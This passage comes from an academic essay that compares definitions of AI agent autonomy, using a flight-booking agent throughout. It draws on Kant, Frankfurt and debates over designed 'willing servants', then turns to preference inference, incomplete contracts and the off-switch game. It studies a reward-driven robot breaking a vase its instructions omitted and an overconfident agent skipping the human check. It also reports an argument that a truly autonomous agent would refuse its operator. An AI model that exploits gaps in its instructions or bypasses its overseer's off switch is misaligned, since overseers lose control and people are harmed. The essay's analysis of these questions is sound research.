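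Huber's complaint about agents with externally dominated goals was aimed partly at this definition. Luck and d'Inverno imply that motivations are internal, but Huber observes that they don't require them to originate inside the agent. He criticises Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) on similar grounds. Their autonomous entity has several top-level goals, some of which it must maintain over time, and is free to choose between them, but they say it doesn't matter where the goals came from. The standing assistant could pass that test too, if it has to keep both her costs and her calendar under control. Huber is right about the wording, because without a rule about origins, "goals of its own" can simply mean goals stored inside the agent.

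Luck and colleagues later called goal generation the "strong" view of autonomy, and independence the "weak" one. On the strong view, an agent either can generate its own goals or can't, and nobody can control its autonomy from outside. A designer can only choose its motivations and leave the rest to the agent. *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* warns that such autonomy could be very dangerous in a tank or a missile, and that independence from a user or designer can often be bad. A traveller, for example, probably wants an agent that can find another flight by itself, but not one that can develop new reasons for travelling.

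### No authority above the agent

An operator's agent can be autonomous on some reading of every definition so far. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, rules this out. The decisive question for Ferreira is whether the agent acts under a mandate, a record of what it may do on somebody's behalf. That person creates the mandate by an act of authorisation and can revoke it. If $J_t$ is the mandate in force at time $t$, an agent is autonomous when

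$$J_t = \varnothing$$

and "delegated" otherwise. The traveller's request, with its budget and dates, is a mandate, and she can withdraw it. Her booking agent is therefore delegated whichever flight it chooses, even if she never looks at what it does.

Ferreira uses the same rule to classify a so-called autonomous car as delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A program that learns a game by playing against itself counts as autonomous. A thermostat's temperature setting is a minimal mandate, but Ferreira doesn't count the thermostat as an agent because it never assesses what matters in its situation.

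Under Ferreira's definition, an agent is autonomous even if somebody else gave it its goal, as long as that person keeps no authority over how it pursues the goal. An autonomous agent can also have an owner and an off switch, because a company that runs the agent on its servers can switch it off without holding a mandate over it. This sounds strange, since most people would take an off switch as a sign of authority. Ferreira distinguishes owning an agent from holding a mandate over it because this helps to trace who must answer for the agent. The person who gave the mandate is responsible while it is in force, and the current owner is responsible when there is none.

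Under this rule, an agent can become autonomous just because its mandate expires. Suppose the traveller authorises her agent until the end of June, but a fault keeps it booking flights in July. The agent became autonomous on 1 July, with the same code and the same goals. "Autonomous" seems an odd word for an agent whose mandate has merely expired, although the definition does correctly identify a problem, which is that nobody authorised the July bookings.

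An advantage of Ferreira's approach is that it measures fidelity separately, as "agency loss":

$$L = V_J(b^J) - V_J(b^*)$$

Here $b^*$ is what the agent did, $b^J$ is the best thing it could have done within its authority, and $V_J$ is the value of each under the mandate. The operator's figures from the flight example can stand in for $V_J$. The early flight costs her the equivalent of 380 euros and the overnight flight 490, including the overnight stop, so booking the overnight flight is a loss of 110 euros. If she had forbidden overnight stops, the booking would violate the agent's authority, which Ferreira scores separately. Serving her badly does not make the agent more or less autonomous in either case.

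Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It reserves "autonomy" for the absence of authority because everyday talk of autonomy mixes up authority, ownership and the origin of goals. That is true, but it is equally a reason to give each of the three its own name instead.

### Reaching a goal without help

Roboticists often care less about who directs a machine than about whether it can operate without help. Goodrich and colleagues cite a two-part definition by Bradshaw and colleagues (2004): self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, and self-sufficiency, "the capability of an entity to take care of itself". Their own measure focuses on self-sufficiency.

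It starts from a set of possible states of the world, some of which are goal states, and a time limit $\tau$. A robot's behaviour potential, $BP$, is the set of all paths through those states that its program can produce within the limit. Its success potential, $SP$, is the set of those paths that pass through a goal state in time. Fulfilment is the ratio of their sizes:

$$\text{Fulfilment} = \frac{|SP|}{|BP|}$$

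A robot with a fulfilment of 1 always succeeds, so it never needs help. At 0 it never succeeds alone.

To illustrate, Goodrich and colleagues simulated a robot on a 17-by-17 grid. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the top right, past an irregular wall with narrow passages. At each step it chooses one of the four compass directions. It moves as intended with probability $\rho$ and otherwise slips in one of the other three. It receives a reward of 2 at the goal and a penalty of 1 whenever it moves toward a wall. A discount factor, $\gamma$, reduces the value of later rewards. For each setting, they computed the best program for those rewards and ran it 50 times.

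| | Slippery grid | Reliable grid |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of moving as intended, $\rho$ | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Time limit, $\tau$ | 40 steps | 60 steps |
| Runs that reached the goal | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Fulfilment | 0 | 1 |

The paper gives the probability of each slip as $\rho/3$, which must be a misprint for $(1-\rho)/3$. With the printed formula, the four probabilities add up to 0.8 when $\rho = 0.4$ and 1.8 when $\rho = 0.9$. The corrected formula gives 0.2 for each slip in the slippery grid, which matches the paper's statement that the robot slips 60% of the time.

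The robot on the slippery grid mostly stayed near its starting corner, which was the best policy for its rewards. The goal is at least 32 moves away, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the reward of 2 is worth less than 0.08 at the start, and going through a passage risks a penalty of 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, the goal can be worth about 1.9 at the start. A robot can therefore follow the best policy for its rewards and still have a fulfilment of zero. Those rewards are the designer's attempt to express what the robot should do, so the designer is partly responsible for the failure.

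Goodrich and colleagues also define levels of autonomy, but they compare the cases in which robots succeed rather than these ratios. One robot has a higher level than another only if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in at least one more. They tested this by running three programs 50 times each on a slippery grid, with matching random numbers. The first succeeded in every run where the second did, and in others, so it has the higher level. The third reached the goal only twice, but in one of those runs both others failed. So neither the first nor the third has a higher level than the other, although the first succeeded far more often.

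The measure counts the goals an agent reaches, regardless of whose they are. Suppose a booking agent handles 100 requests without help. It buys a ticket to the right city every time, meets all of its operator's wishes 80 times, and always picks an airline that pays the agent's designer a commission. If success means buying a ticket to the right city, the agent's fulfilment is 1. If it means meeting all the operator's wishes, fulfilment is 0.8. If it means earning the commission, fulfilment is 1.

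If the goal states are the operator's wishes, fulfilment comes close to autonomy as fidelity, but it gives a rate instead of a yes-or-no verdict. This is an improvement, because an agent that fails one booking in five doesn't seem to lose its autonomy. But fulfilment resembles fidelity here only because someone entered the operator's wishes as the goal, and the formula would work equally well with the designer's wishes.

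Goodrich and colleagues reply to those who consider self-direction essential that choosing goals also requires an algorithm, so one can measure how well an agent fulfils it. But one would still have to specify in advance which choices of goal count as successes, and a high score on someone else's list is hardly evidence that an agent directs itself.

### Where the definitions conflict

Many of these definitions concern different properties. It can be true at once that nobody supervised the booking agent, that the traveller set its goal and could have cancelled the errand, and that it succeeds four times in five. If one engineer calls the agent autonomous because it worked alone, and another disagrees because the traveller set its goal, they can settle the matter by saying that it has executive autonomy but not goal autonomy.

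The dispute about whether autonomy comes in degrees is similar. Sanchis sorts definitions by whether they cover the whole agent or part of it, whether they refer to other agents, and whether they allow degrees. Barber's definition covers one goal at a time and refers to other agents. It allows degrees because an agent can have a partial say in a decision, such as a third. Luck and d'Inverno's definition covers the whole agent and doesn't refer to other agents. It doesn't allow degrees because it depends on whether the agent has any motivations.

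Other disagreements remain even when the terms are clear. Franklin and Graesser accept a built-in drive to obey as the agent's own agenda, while Castelfranchi regards executing programmed orders as the opposite of goal autonomy. Both accounts concern where the same agent's goals come from, and they can't both be right about whether those goals are its own.

Ferreira and Castelfranchi would classify a human travel agent differently. A travel agent has their own motives and adopts the client's goal for a fee, so Castelfranchi would call them autonomous. But they act under a mandate that the client can revoke, which makes them delegated in Ferreira's scheme. The classifications reverse for a program that someone has set to buy cheap tickets forever and cannot recall. It has no mandate, so it is autonomous for Ferreira (provided it qualifies as an agent at all), but not for Castelfranchi, because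 it only executes a goal written into it from outside. Castelfranchi's answers seem closer to ordinary usage in both cases, because a person who takes on a client usually remains autonomous.

The definitions also conflict over asking for help. Suppose the early flight has sold out and the agent asks the operator whether her 400-euro limit is firm. Her answer lets it book correctly in cases where it would otherwise fail. Goodrich and colleagues say that a robot with such help has a higher level of autonomy because it succeeds in more cases. Feng and colleagues would rate an agent designed to ask as less autonomous than one designed to guess. A developer who wanted to make the agent more autonomous would therefore add the question under Goodrich's definition but remove it under Feng's.

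Sanchis's own proposal conflicts with fidelity most directly. Under it, an agent is autonomous with regard to a feature, such as how it moves around a network, if it can choose among ways of using that feature and the choice is partly random. Sanchis built an agent that visited Linux machines and collected the names of logged-in users. After an ordinary rule had selected a route, a random draw could keep it, switch to a random hop or end the trip. The randomness is meant to protect the agent from command. By the same reasoning, a booking agent would gain autonomy over departure times if it occasionally, at random, disregarded the operator's preference for mornings. It would be harder to command, but choosing at random wouldn't make it self-governing either.

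The table applies the main definitions to three versions of the booking agent, assuming the early flight is available and the operator wants it.

| Definition | Books the early flight unattended | Books the overnight flight unattended | Has her decide every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (Hexmoor and colleagues) | Yes | No | Depends on the reading |
| No direct intervention (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Yes | Yes | No |
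| No intervention in decisions (Barber and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Designed to run without the user (Feng and colleagues) | High level | High level | Low level |
| Executive autonomy (Castelfranchi) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goal autonomy (Castelfranchi) | No | No | No |
| Own agenda (Franklin and Graesser) | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Motivations (Luck and d'Inverno) | Only if it has motivations | Only if it has motivations | Only if it has motivations |
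| No mandate in force (Ferreira) | No | No | No |
| Fulfilment (Goodrich and colleagues) | Counts as a success | Success only if any ticket will do | Fails without her |

Only the fidelity and fulfilment definitions can distinguish the early flight from the overnight one, and fulfilment does so only if the operator's wishes define success. Under all the other definitions, an agent can serve its operator badly without being less autonomous.

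## Can an agent govern itself if its goals come from someone else?

In computer scientists' terms, the booking agent has executive autonomy but not goal autonomy. Philosophers, who mostly write about the autonomy of persons, ask the harder question of whether a person's motives are really their own. Taking a goal from somebody else doesn't settle this, since a travel agent who takes on a client's goal usually remains autonomous.

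### Kant and the self-given law

For Immanuel Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law it follows, and heteronomous when the law comes from anywhere else. A principle of action, which Kant calls a maxim, qualifies as a law only if one could will that everybody act on it. Gransche points out in *Normgiving Technology?* that a will can give itself a law it didn't invent. People find many of their principles in their society and its traditions, and they are autonomous because they can choose which of these to accept as binding.

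Kant also regards a will as heteronomous if its own appetites govern it. On this view, a goal that comes from another person is no less compatible with autonomy than one that comes from appetite. An operator's preference could therefore have the same role in an agent's reasoning as hunger has in a person's. The agent would take the preference into account, then decide whether to act on it.

### Would an autonomous agent refuse its operator?

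Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, complain that AI researchers, including Franklin and Graesser, confuse autonomy with independence. A merely independent caregiver robot might cook its owner's cat for dinner. Hooker and Kim argue that a truly autonomous one could not:

1. An autonomous action is one that the agent's own reasons can explain.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
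3. Reasons are coherent only if they satisfy ethical principles.
4. Therefore, an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The first premise separates actions from mere behaviour. A hiccup has causes but no reasons, whereas holding your breath to stop the hiccups has both. A machine's behaviour could also be explained by both its circuits and its reasons, so Hooker and Kim see no obstacle in principle to an autonomous machine.

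The third premise rests on the idea that a reason must hold for everyone it applies to. Suppose someone lies because it is convenient. If everybody did the same, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would stop being useful. The principle still permits some lies. Office workers in Amsterdam told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was. They wanted to avoid giving away the hiding place, and lying would have achieved that even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

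Suppose the operator tells her booking agent to claim a bereavement fare, a discount for people travelling to a funeral, because it would make her conference trip cheaper. If every traveller who wanted a cheaper ticket did this, airlines would demand proof or drop the discount. Hooker and Kim's principle would therefore require a truly autonomous agent to refuse. In their closest example, a robot grabs its owner's arm to stop a theft. They think this doesn't violate the owner's autonomy, because stealing isn't an exercise of autonomy. Locking the owner in a closet to prevent tax fraud would violate it, since that would also prevent many ethical actions.

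Under Hexmoor and colleagues' definition of autonomy as fidelity, the agent isn't autonomous if it refuses to claim the bereavement fare, but under Hooker and Kim's, it isn't autonomous if it claims the fare. The two accounts needn't conflict when the operator wants nothing unethical. None of Hooker and Kim's premises concerns where an agent's goals come from, so by their account an agent could take every goal from its operator and still be autonomous.

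The argument depends on the third premise, which is doubtful. A liar's reasons seem to explain her lie perfectly well: she wanted the discount and expected few others to try the same trick. Hooker and Kim say that anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an action must take them to justify it for everybody, but the liar may not think her lie was justified. Their view also implies that the lie was mere behaviour, like a hiccup, which makes it hard to see why anyone should blame her.

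Hooker and Kim also set a demanding standard for machines, under which a truly autonomous machine has to form its own plans, give reasons for them, and test those reasons in their most general form. They imagine an ambulance with a separate rule for each route and hour, each telling it to use its siren to save time on non-emergency trips. Each rule passes the test by itself because it applies so rarely. The real reason, to get there faster, fails because drivers would ignore sirens if every ambulance used them to save time. Hooker and Kim add that a neural network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour rather than a reason for it. A language model can easily write a justification for booking a flight, but the justification helps meet this standard only if it led the model to choose that flight.

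Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, start from Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should try to work out what people want and stay uncertain enough about it to ask. They object that what people want is sometimes not worth doing, so a machine should also assess which goals are good. They don't expect this to produce autonomy in Kant's sense, which they think machines may never have. An agent might therefore refuse the bereavement fare for a good reason without being autonomous in that sense.

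### Are machines always governed from outside?

Gransche thinks that "autonomous" is only a metaphor when applied to machines. Unlike an autonomous being, a technical system can't reject a goal that others give it, because it works according to its designers' specifications. It is therefore always heteronomous. A self-driving car may choose between the fastest and shortest routes to Munich. To be autonomous, it would have to be able to decide that it didn't want to go to Munich today, and Gransche observes that such a car would no longer be useful.

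The argument depends on the premise that a technical system can't reject a goal. Some agents do turn down requests, but Gransche could reply that their developers trained them to. The objection would then be that somebody made the agent the way it is, which might also have been true of us. Petersen's *Designing People to Serve* answers a similar argument about whether designed beings could be persons. If God had designed humans, that argument would rule us out too, and it would be odd if our ethical standing depended on whether he had. It seems just as odd for our autonomy to depend on it.

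Gransche's idea of autonomy also conflicts with Hooker and Kim's. Gransche holds that an autonomous person can accept that a rule applies to everyone and still make a one-time exception for themselves, and that no robot could do this. For Hooker and Kim, somebody who makes such an exception has incoherent reasons and isn't acting autonomously. Gransche can answer that autonomy depends on being able to make the exception, whether or not one ever does.

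Gros, Tessier and Pichevin (2012), in *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, make a more modest distinction, close to Castelfranchi's, between autonomy of means, which robots have, and autonomy of ends, which they do not. The distinction becomes less clear as the goal gets broader, because choosing means becomes more like choosing ends. An agent told to book a flight to a conference chooses only the means, but an agent told to keep the operator's working life in order has to decide whether she should go to the conference at all.

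### What would it take to endorse a wish to serve?

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), explained self-government by how a person's desires relate to one another. He distinguished three kinds of attitude:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire.
- A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves one to act.

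A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand them, without wanting the craving to make her take it. She has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. An unwilling addict has the craving but wants it not to move him, so he takes the drug against his own will. Frankfurt's "wanton" doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, though he can still be very good at working out how to get what he wants.

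Suppose, generously, that a booking agent has desires. If it wants to book the flight its operator prefers but has no attitude towards that want, it is a wanton, however well it compares fares. Programming it to tell her that it loves to help wouldn't change this. To endorse its wish to serve her, it would have to want that wish to move it, and this second want would have to make some difference. For example, suppose the agent also wanted to finish quickly. It might notice that it had been skipping the last page of search results, and make itself read that page because it wanted its concern for her to guide what it did.

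One can then argue that people act of their own free will when they act on a desire they want to be moved by, and that an agent could want to be moved by its wish to serve, so it could serve of its own free will. This argument depends on its first premise, which Gary Watson attacked in 1975. Second-order volitions, which are desires to be moved by particular desires, are still just desires, so it is unclear why they should represent the person any more than first-order ones do. If each desire needs approval from a higher-order one, the process never ends, and Watson thought it arbitrary to stop it with a "decisive commitment". According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that this notion had been "terribly obscure".

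Watson's objection is even more serious for software, because a designer could install both a wish and the agent's approval of it. If the wish isn't the agent's own because a designer put it there, the approval isn't either.

### Reshaping one's own controls

Margaret Boden explains autonomy in terms of control over behaviour, and Wheeler, in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, describes the three aspects of control she considers important. The first is how far an agent's own experience has shaped its responses. A booking agent that has learned from one traveller's corrections for two years will behave differently from a copy that worked for somebody else. The second is how far its mechanisms arise from within, without a designer imposing them. Wheeler's example is a simulation in which virtual birds form a flock although each follows only three rules about its neighbours, and no rule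 describes the flock. The third is how far the agent can examine and change its own mechanisms. An agent might notice that its operator keeps rejecting the flights it ranks highest, and replace its rule of sorting by price.

Each aspect of autonomy comes in degrees, so an agent that serves someone else could still have a good deal of it. This assumes that control over one's own mechanisms is enough. Wheeler thinks a fully autonomous agent must also be able to form its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. By that standard, the agent's autonomy depends largely on how much it can revise, including whether it can give up its wish to serve.

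### An agent built to endorse its operator's preferences

Suppose a designer makes an agent that wants to satisfy its operator's preferences, wants that desire to motivate it, and enjoys its work. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) imagines "willing servants" of roughly this kind. They are about as intelligent as humans, could leave at any time, and have no desires unrelated to their service. Nobody brainwashed them, since they have always wanted to serve.

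Frankfurt considered a similar human case, an addict who is delighted to be addicted. The craving would move him even if he didn't want it to, so his will isn't free. But Frankfurt held that he takes the drug freely, because he wants to have the desire that moves him. By the same reasoning, an agent built to endorse its wish to serve would serve freely. On Frankfurt's account, it doesn't matter how the agent came to have that wish.

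Historical accounts of autonomy say that it does make a difference. Bales retells an example from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), in which Ann is an industrious graduate student and Beth is thriving in a less industrious way. A dean who disapproves of Beth hypnotises her into being like Ann. The example supports this argument:

1. After the hypnosis, Ann and Beth have the same psychology in all relevant respects.
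2. Ann is autonomous, and Beth is much less so.
3. Therefore, autonomy depends partly on how people came to have their motives.

The argument depends on the second premise. Many people find it obvious, but a follower of Frankfurt can say that although the dean wronged the old Beth, the new Beth governs herself as well as Ann does. The example also fits designed agents imperfectly, because the dean overwrote values that Beth already had.

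Mele answers by distinguishing compelling a desire from merely causing it. On Bales's reading, a creator compels a desire if the creature can't in practice get rid of it. A willing servant can't get rid of its wish to serve, because it has no contrary desire that might lead it to change. Humans can't get rid of hunger either, but they have many other desires that they can get rid of or acquire later in life.

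*Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) compares people with machines using John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's concept of guidance control, which has two conditions. A person must act through a decision-making process that is moderately responsive to reasons, and must have made that process their own by understanding how it works and taking responsibility for it. Running inside an agent is therefore not enough to make a process installed by a designer the agent's own. The designer could also install a tendency to accept responsibility, but that would raise the same question of whether the tendency is the agent's own.

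Battaglia concludes that no machine could meet these conditions, however advanced. In her view, taking responsibility requires beings who recognise one another as equals and can demand and give reasons. Her argument depends on the premise that machines can never take part in such relationships. She gives reasons to think that present systems don't, but these are weaker evidence about what future ones could do.

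### The deferential wife

Thomas Hill's 1973 paper *Servility and Self-Respect* describes a wife devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Nobody forces her to, but Bales thinks her servility reduces her autonomy. A willing servant's desires depend even more completely on someone else's, since the wife presumably keeps some of her own. Bales concludes that the servant has even less autonomy.

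The argument depends on the premise that the wife's devotion itself reduces her autonomy. Her autonomy may instead be reduced because she learned from childhood that wives should serve, or because she gave up things she wanted, and neither is true of the servant. Bales accepts that her desires may come from internalised oppression, but would judge a father who was equally servile towards his children in much the same way. Bales agrees with Hill's explanation that she lacks self-respect, since someone who always acts on another's desires fails to respond to their own worth. This explanation requires the agent to have worth of its own. Bales assumes this of some future AI systems but not of present ones, so the argument doesn't yet apply to booking agents.

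Bales's argument identifies a difficulty for autonomy as fidelity. Bales distinguishes an agent that wants to serve from one that directly wants to do something useful, such as vacuuming. Only the first adopts its operator's goals in Castelfranchi's sense, and so follows her changes of mind. Following her preferences in this way makes the agent autonomous under the 2003 definition, but Bales holds that it would deprive a more sophisticated agent of its autonomy.

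### Petersen's defence of designed servants

Petersen defends the creation of artificial people who love their work, such as a robot that enjoys clean laundry as much as humans enjoy a good meal. To show that such design needn't reduce autonomy, he imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can create a person to almost any specification:

1. Natural selection could one day produce humans with a much stronger inborn love of art or science, and they would be no less autonomous than we are.
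2. The machine could make an exact duplicate of one of them.
3. If two people are exactly alike, how each came into existence makes no difference to their autonomy.
4. Therefore, the designed person would be as autonomous as we are.

Petersen then argues that three people with equally strong inborn desires are equally free, even if one wants to sculpt, another to look after someone else's children and a third to do laundry.

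The argument depends on the third premise. Mele's example does not refute it, because Beth already existed when the dean changed her. Petersen suspects that people who object to designed desires are thinking of brainwashing, and in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) he had already agreed that it is wrong to give an existing person servile desires against their will. Anyone who rejects the premise needs a reason to think that designing a person's first desires is also a kind of compulsion.

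Petersen and Bales are partly discussing different agents. Petersen's servants can reflect on their desires and reason themselves out of them, much as Gandhi could decide not to eat. It would be wrong to make them keep working if they did reason themselves out of wanting to. That may satisfy Mele's condition as Bales reads it. But Petersen concedes that a servant might be about as unlikely to give up doing laundry as humans are to give up food and sex. It would be hard to tell such a servant from one that couldn't change its mind.

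Petersen also offers Kantians a dilemma in the 2007 paper. If a laundry robot is capable of autonomy, then doing laundry is its own permissible goal, and letting it pursue that goal respects its autonomy. If it isn't capable of autonomy, it can't be wronged any more than a washing machine can. This argument works only if autonomy is all or nothing. Petersen recognises that autonomy might come in degrees, and that a life devoted to laundry might have less of it. He considers this the strongest form of the Kantian objection, and admits elsewhere that he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about the servants he defends.

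### Human values also come from others

Parents, teachers and friends shape what people want, usually before they are old enough to object. Anyone who thinks that implanted desires undermine autonomy must either explain why upbringing doesn't or accept that nobody is autonomous. Bales considers Mele's explanation, that people can shed many of the desires they grow up with, but prefers another, that an influence undermines autonomy when whoever exerts it fails to respect the agency of the person they are shaping, for instance by creating them as a tool.

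The explanation Bales prefers has the odd consequence that parents' motives can affect how far their child governs herself. Suppose two couples bring up their daughters in exactly the same way, and both daughters come to love running the family hotel. One couple wanted their daughter to be happy, while the other wanted free labour. If both daughters are equally able to question their upbringing and leave, it seems strange to say that one governs herself less because of a motive she may never discover. The second couple may have behaved worse, but that doesn't make their daughter less autonomous.

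Mele's explanation is more convincing, for both software and people. An agent can govern itself with goals from someone else if it can examine them and give them up when it finds good reason to. A booking agent with that ability might decide that its operator's trips weren't worth the fuel and stop booking them. Few operators would want an agent like that, so designers have a commercial reason to build agents that can't reconsider whom they serve.

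## What must hold between operator and agent for the definition to work?

Hexmoor and colleagues define an autonomous device as one that faithfully carries out its human's preferences. This definition works only if the human has settled preferences, the device can learn them, and no one else's preferences count. The device must also be able to tell when to ask, because it will sometimes know too little to act. Booking a flight comes close to meeting all these conditions, so the definition looks better for flights than it would for most errands.

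### Operators without a settled ranking

An operator with settled preferences can compare any two outcomes and say which she prefers, or that she likes them equally. People often can't do this, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. Somebody facing that choice may prefer neither option without being indifferent, which they call a "preferential gap". If she were indifferent, a small bonus for staying, such as 50 euros, would make her prefer to stay, but it wouldn't.

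An agent that scores each outcome with a single number must rank any two outcomes or treat them as equal, so it can't represent a gap in its operator's preferences. It will find a best option even if its operator has none. Suppose the operator has no preference between staying in her country and moving to another, and the agent accepts a job abroad for her. It hasn't gone against her preferences, but it hasn't carried them out either.

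One remedy is for the agent to store ranges instead of exact values. Suppose the operator who needs a flight has never worked out how much she would pay to avoid an overnight stop, and her agent records only a range of 50 to 200 euros. The overnight flight is 90 euros cheaper than the early one. That saving falls inside the range, so the agent can't rank the two flights and has a reason to ask her. If the saving were 30 euros, the agent could book the early flight without asking, and if it were 300 euros, it could book the overnight one.

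Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct many of their preferences when they face a choice. A traveler might judge a flight separately on price, comfort and emissions, and only then decide how much each matters. Until she does, there is no ranking for an agent to discover. But they accept that people are usually willing to make such trade-offs in narrow tasks such as travel planning. The assumption that preferences are settled is therefore fairly safe for an agent that books flights, but much less safe for one that manages its operator's career.

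### What a choice reveals

Operators state only some of what they want, so an agent has to infer the rest from what they do. Economists call the results "revealed preferences". AI researchers usually allow for human error with a model called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that a person makes choice $c$, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is how good that choice is for her on average, and $\beta$ is how reliably she picks the better option. In the flight example, the early flight costs the operator the equivalent of 380 euros and the afternoon flight 440. If $\beta$ is 0, she picks between them at random. If $\beta$ is 0.02 per euro, she picks the early flight about 77% of the time, and if it is 0.1, more than 99% of the time. An agent uses the model in reverse, looking for values of $U$ that would make her actual choices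 likely.

Many different values would explain the same booking. The early flight costs 30 euros more than the afternoon one. If the operator buys it anyway, the agent can guess that a morning departure is worth at least 30 euros to her, but not whether it is worth 31 or 300. The departure time may not be the reason, since she may want to sit with a colleague who has already booked. More bookings help only if they differ in useful ways. Ten morning flights that were each the cheapest that day provide almost no evidence that she likes mornings.

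The formula's probabilities depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by $U$, so they stay the same if both change sign. The same bookings therefore fit a woman who likes early flights and usually picks what she likes, and one who hates them and usually picks what she hates. The bookings alone can't rule out the second explanation, even though it is implausible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that telling the agent to favour simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem.

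An agent therefore needs some assumption about how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An agent would then learn more from a booking that the operator considered for twenty minutes than from one she made while running for a train. This assumption is reasonable, but it comes from the designer, not from the operator's behavior. The operator can also explain her reasons to an agent that runs on a language model, but only testing can show how well current agents use those explanations.

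### Instructions that can't cover every case

Operators' choices are ambiguous evidence of what they want, but writing down exactly what they want is hard too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it to writing a complete contract, one that specifies what to do in every possible circumstance. Economists and lawyers gave up on complete contracts long ago. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

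Several of the reasons why contracts have gaps apply to the operator's instructions too:

- She doesn't think of every circumstance, such as a strike at the airport.
- She thinks of some that aren't worth the trouble of writing down.
- She can't describe some of what she wants precisely enough for anyone to check, such as a "comfortable" flight.
- She would rather decide some things later, when the conference has published its programme.

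Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in an AI system's objective are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Adding more detail can make matters worse. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a booking agent rewarded heavily for low fares could ignore comfort, and its designer might do better with a weaker reward.

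People cope with gaps in their instructions because they don't read them in isolation. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that the firm could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and that she would feel guilty. Law and custom have supplied an "implied term". A robot that gets a reward for each box and no penalty for breakages will knock the vase over.

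Adding a rule about vases wouldn't solve the general problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, breaking the vase won't matter, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on norms outside the agent's instructions.

Fidelity may require more than following the operator's preferences. Often the operator wants what custom requires. For example, she would hate to see her vase broken. But if the vase belonged to a neighbour she dislikes, a decent worker would still walk around it, following a norm that the operator may not share.

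### When should an agent ask?

When neither past choices nor custom settles a question, an agent can ask its operator. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when this is worthwhile. A robot considering an action can take it, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't know for certain what that is.

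Suppose a booking agent finds a non-refundable ticket. The ticket has a 60% chance of suiting the operator, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance of not suiting her, which would be worth −20.

- If the agent buys the ticket, the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$.
- If it does nothing, the value is 0.
- If it asks an operator who never errs, she accepts a good ticket and refuses a bad one, so the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

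Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in this game, asking a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

Real operators make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer at a rate $e$, whether the ticket is good or bad, asking is worth

$$0.6(1-e)(10) + 0.4e(-20) = 6 - 14e.$$

This is less than zero once $e$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. The agent would then do better to leave the ticket alone without asking.

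A flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err less when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, the operator refuses a good ticket 27% of the time and accepts a bad one 12% of the time. Asking her is then worth 3.4, compared with 3.1 if she made as many mistakes overall but at a flat rate.

How many mistakes an agent should tolerate depends on how sure it is. The table keeps the same stakes and a flat error rate but varies the probability that the ticket suits her.

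| Probability that the ticket is good | Value of buying without asking | Value of asking an operator who never errs | Error rate above which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

At 90% or 99%, an agent that doesn't ask should buy the ticket. Acting without asking is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

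An agent may misjudge how sure it should be. Suppose it puts the probability that its operator wants a purchase at 99% when the real probability is 60%, and the operator errs 5% of the time when asked. The agent will calculate that it should buy without asking, but the true expected value of buying is −2, compared with 5.3 for asking. An overconfident agent therefore can't reliably tell when to ask, because its overconfidence makes asking seem pointless.

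Making agents less confident also has drawbacks. An agent with no idea what its operator wants can't pick a sensible ticket to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from exaggerated uncertainty grows with the number of options. Questions also take up the operator's time, which the game doesn't model. At 99%, even a perfect answer adds only 0.2, so a minor interruption could easily outweigh that gain.

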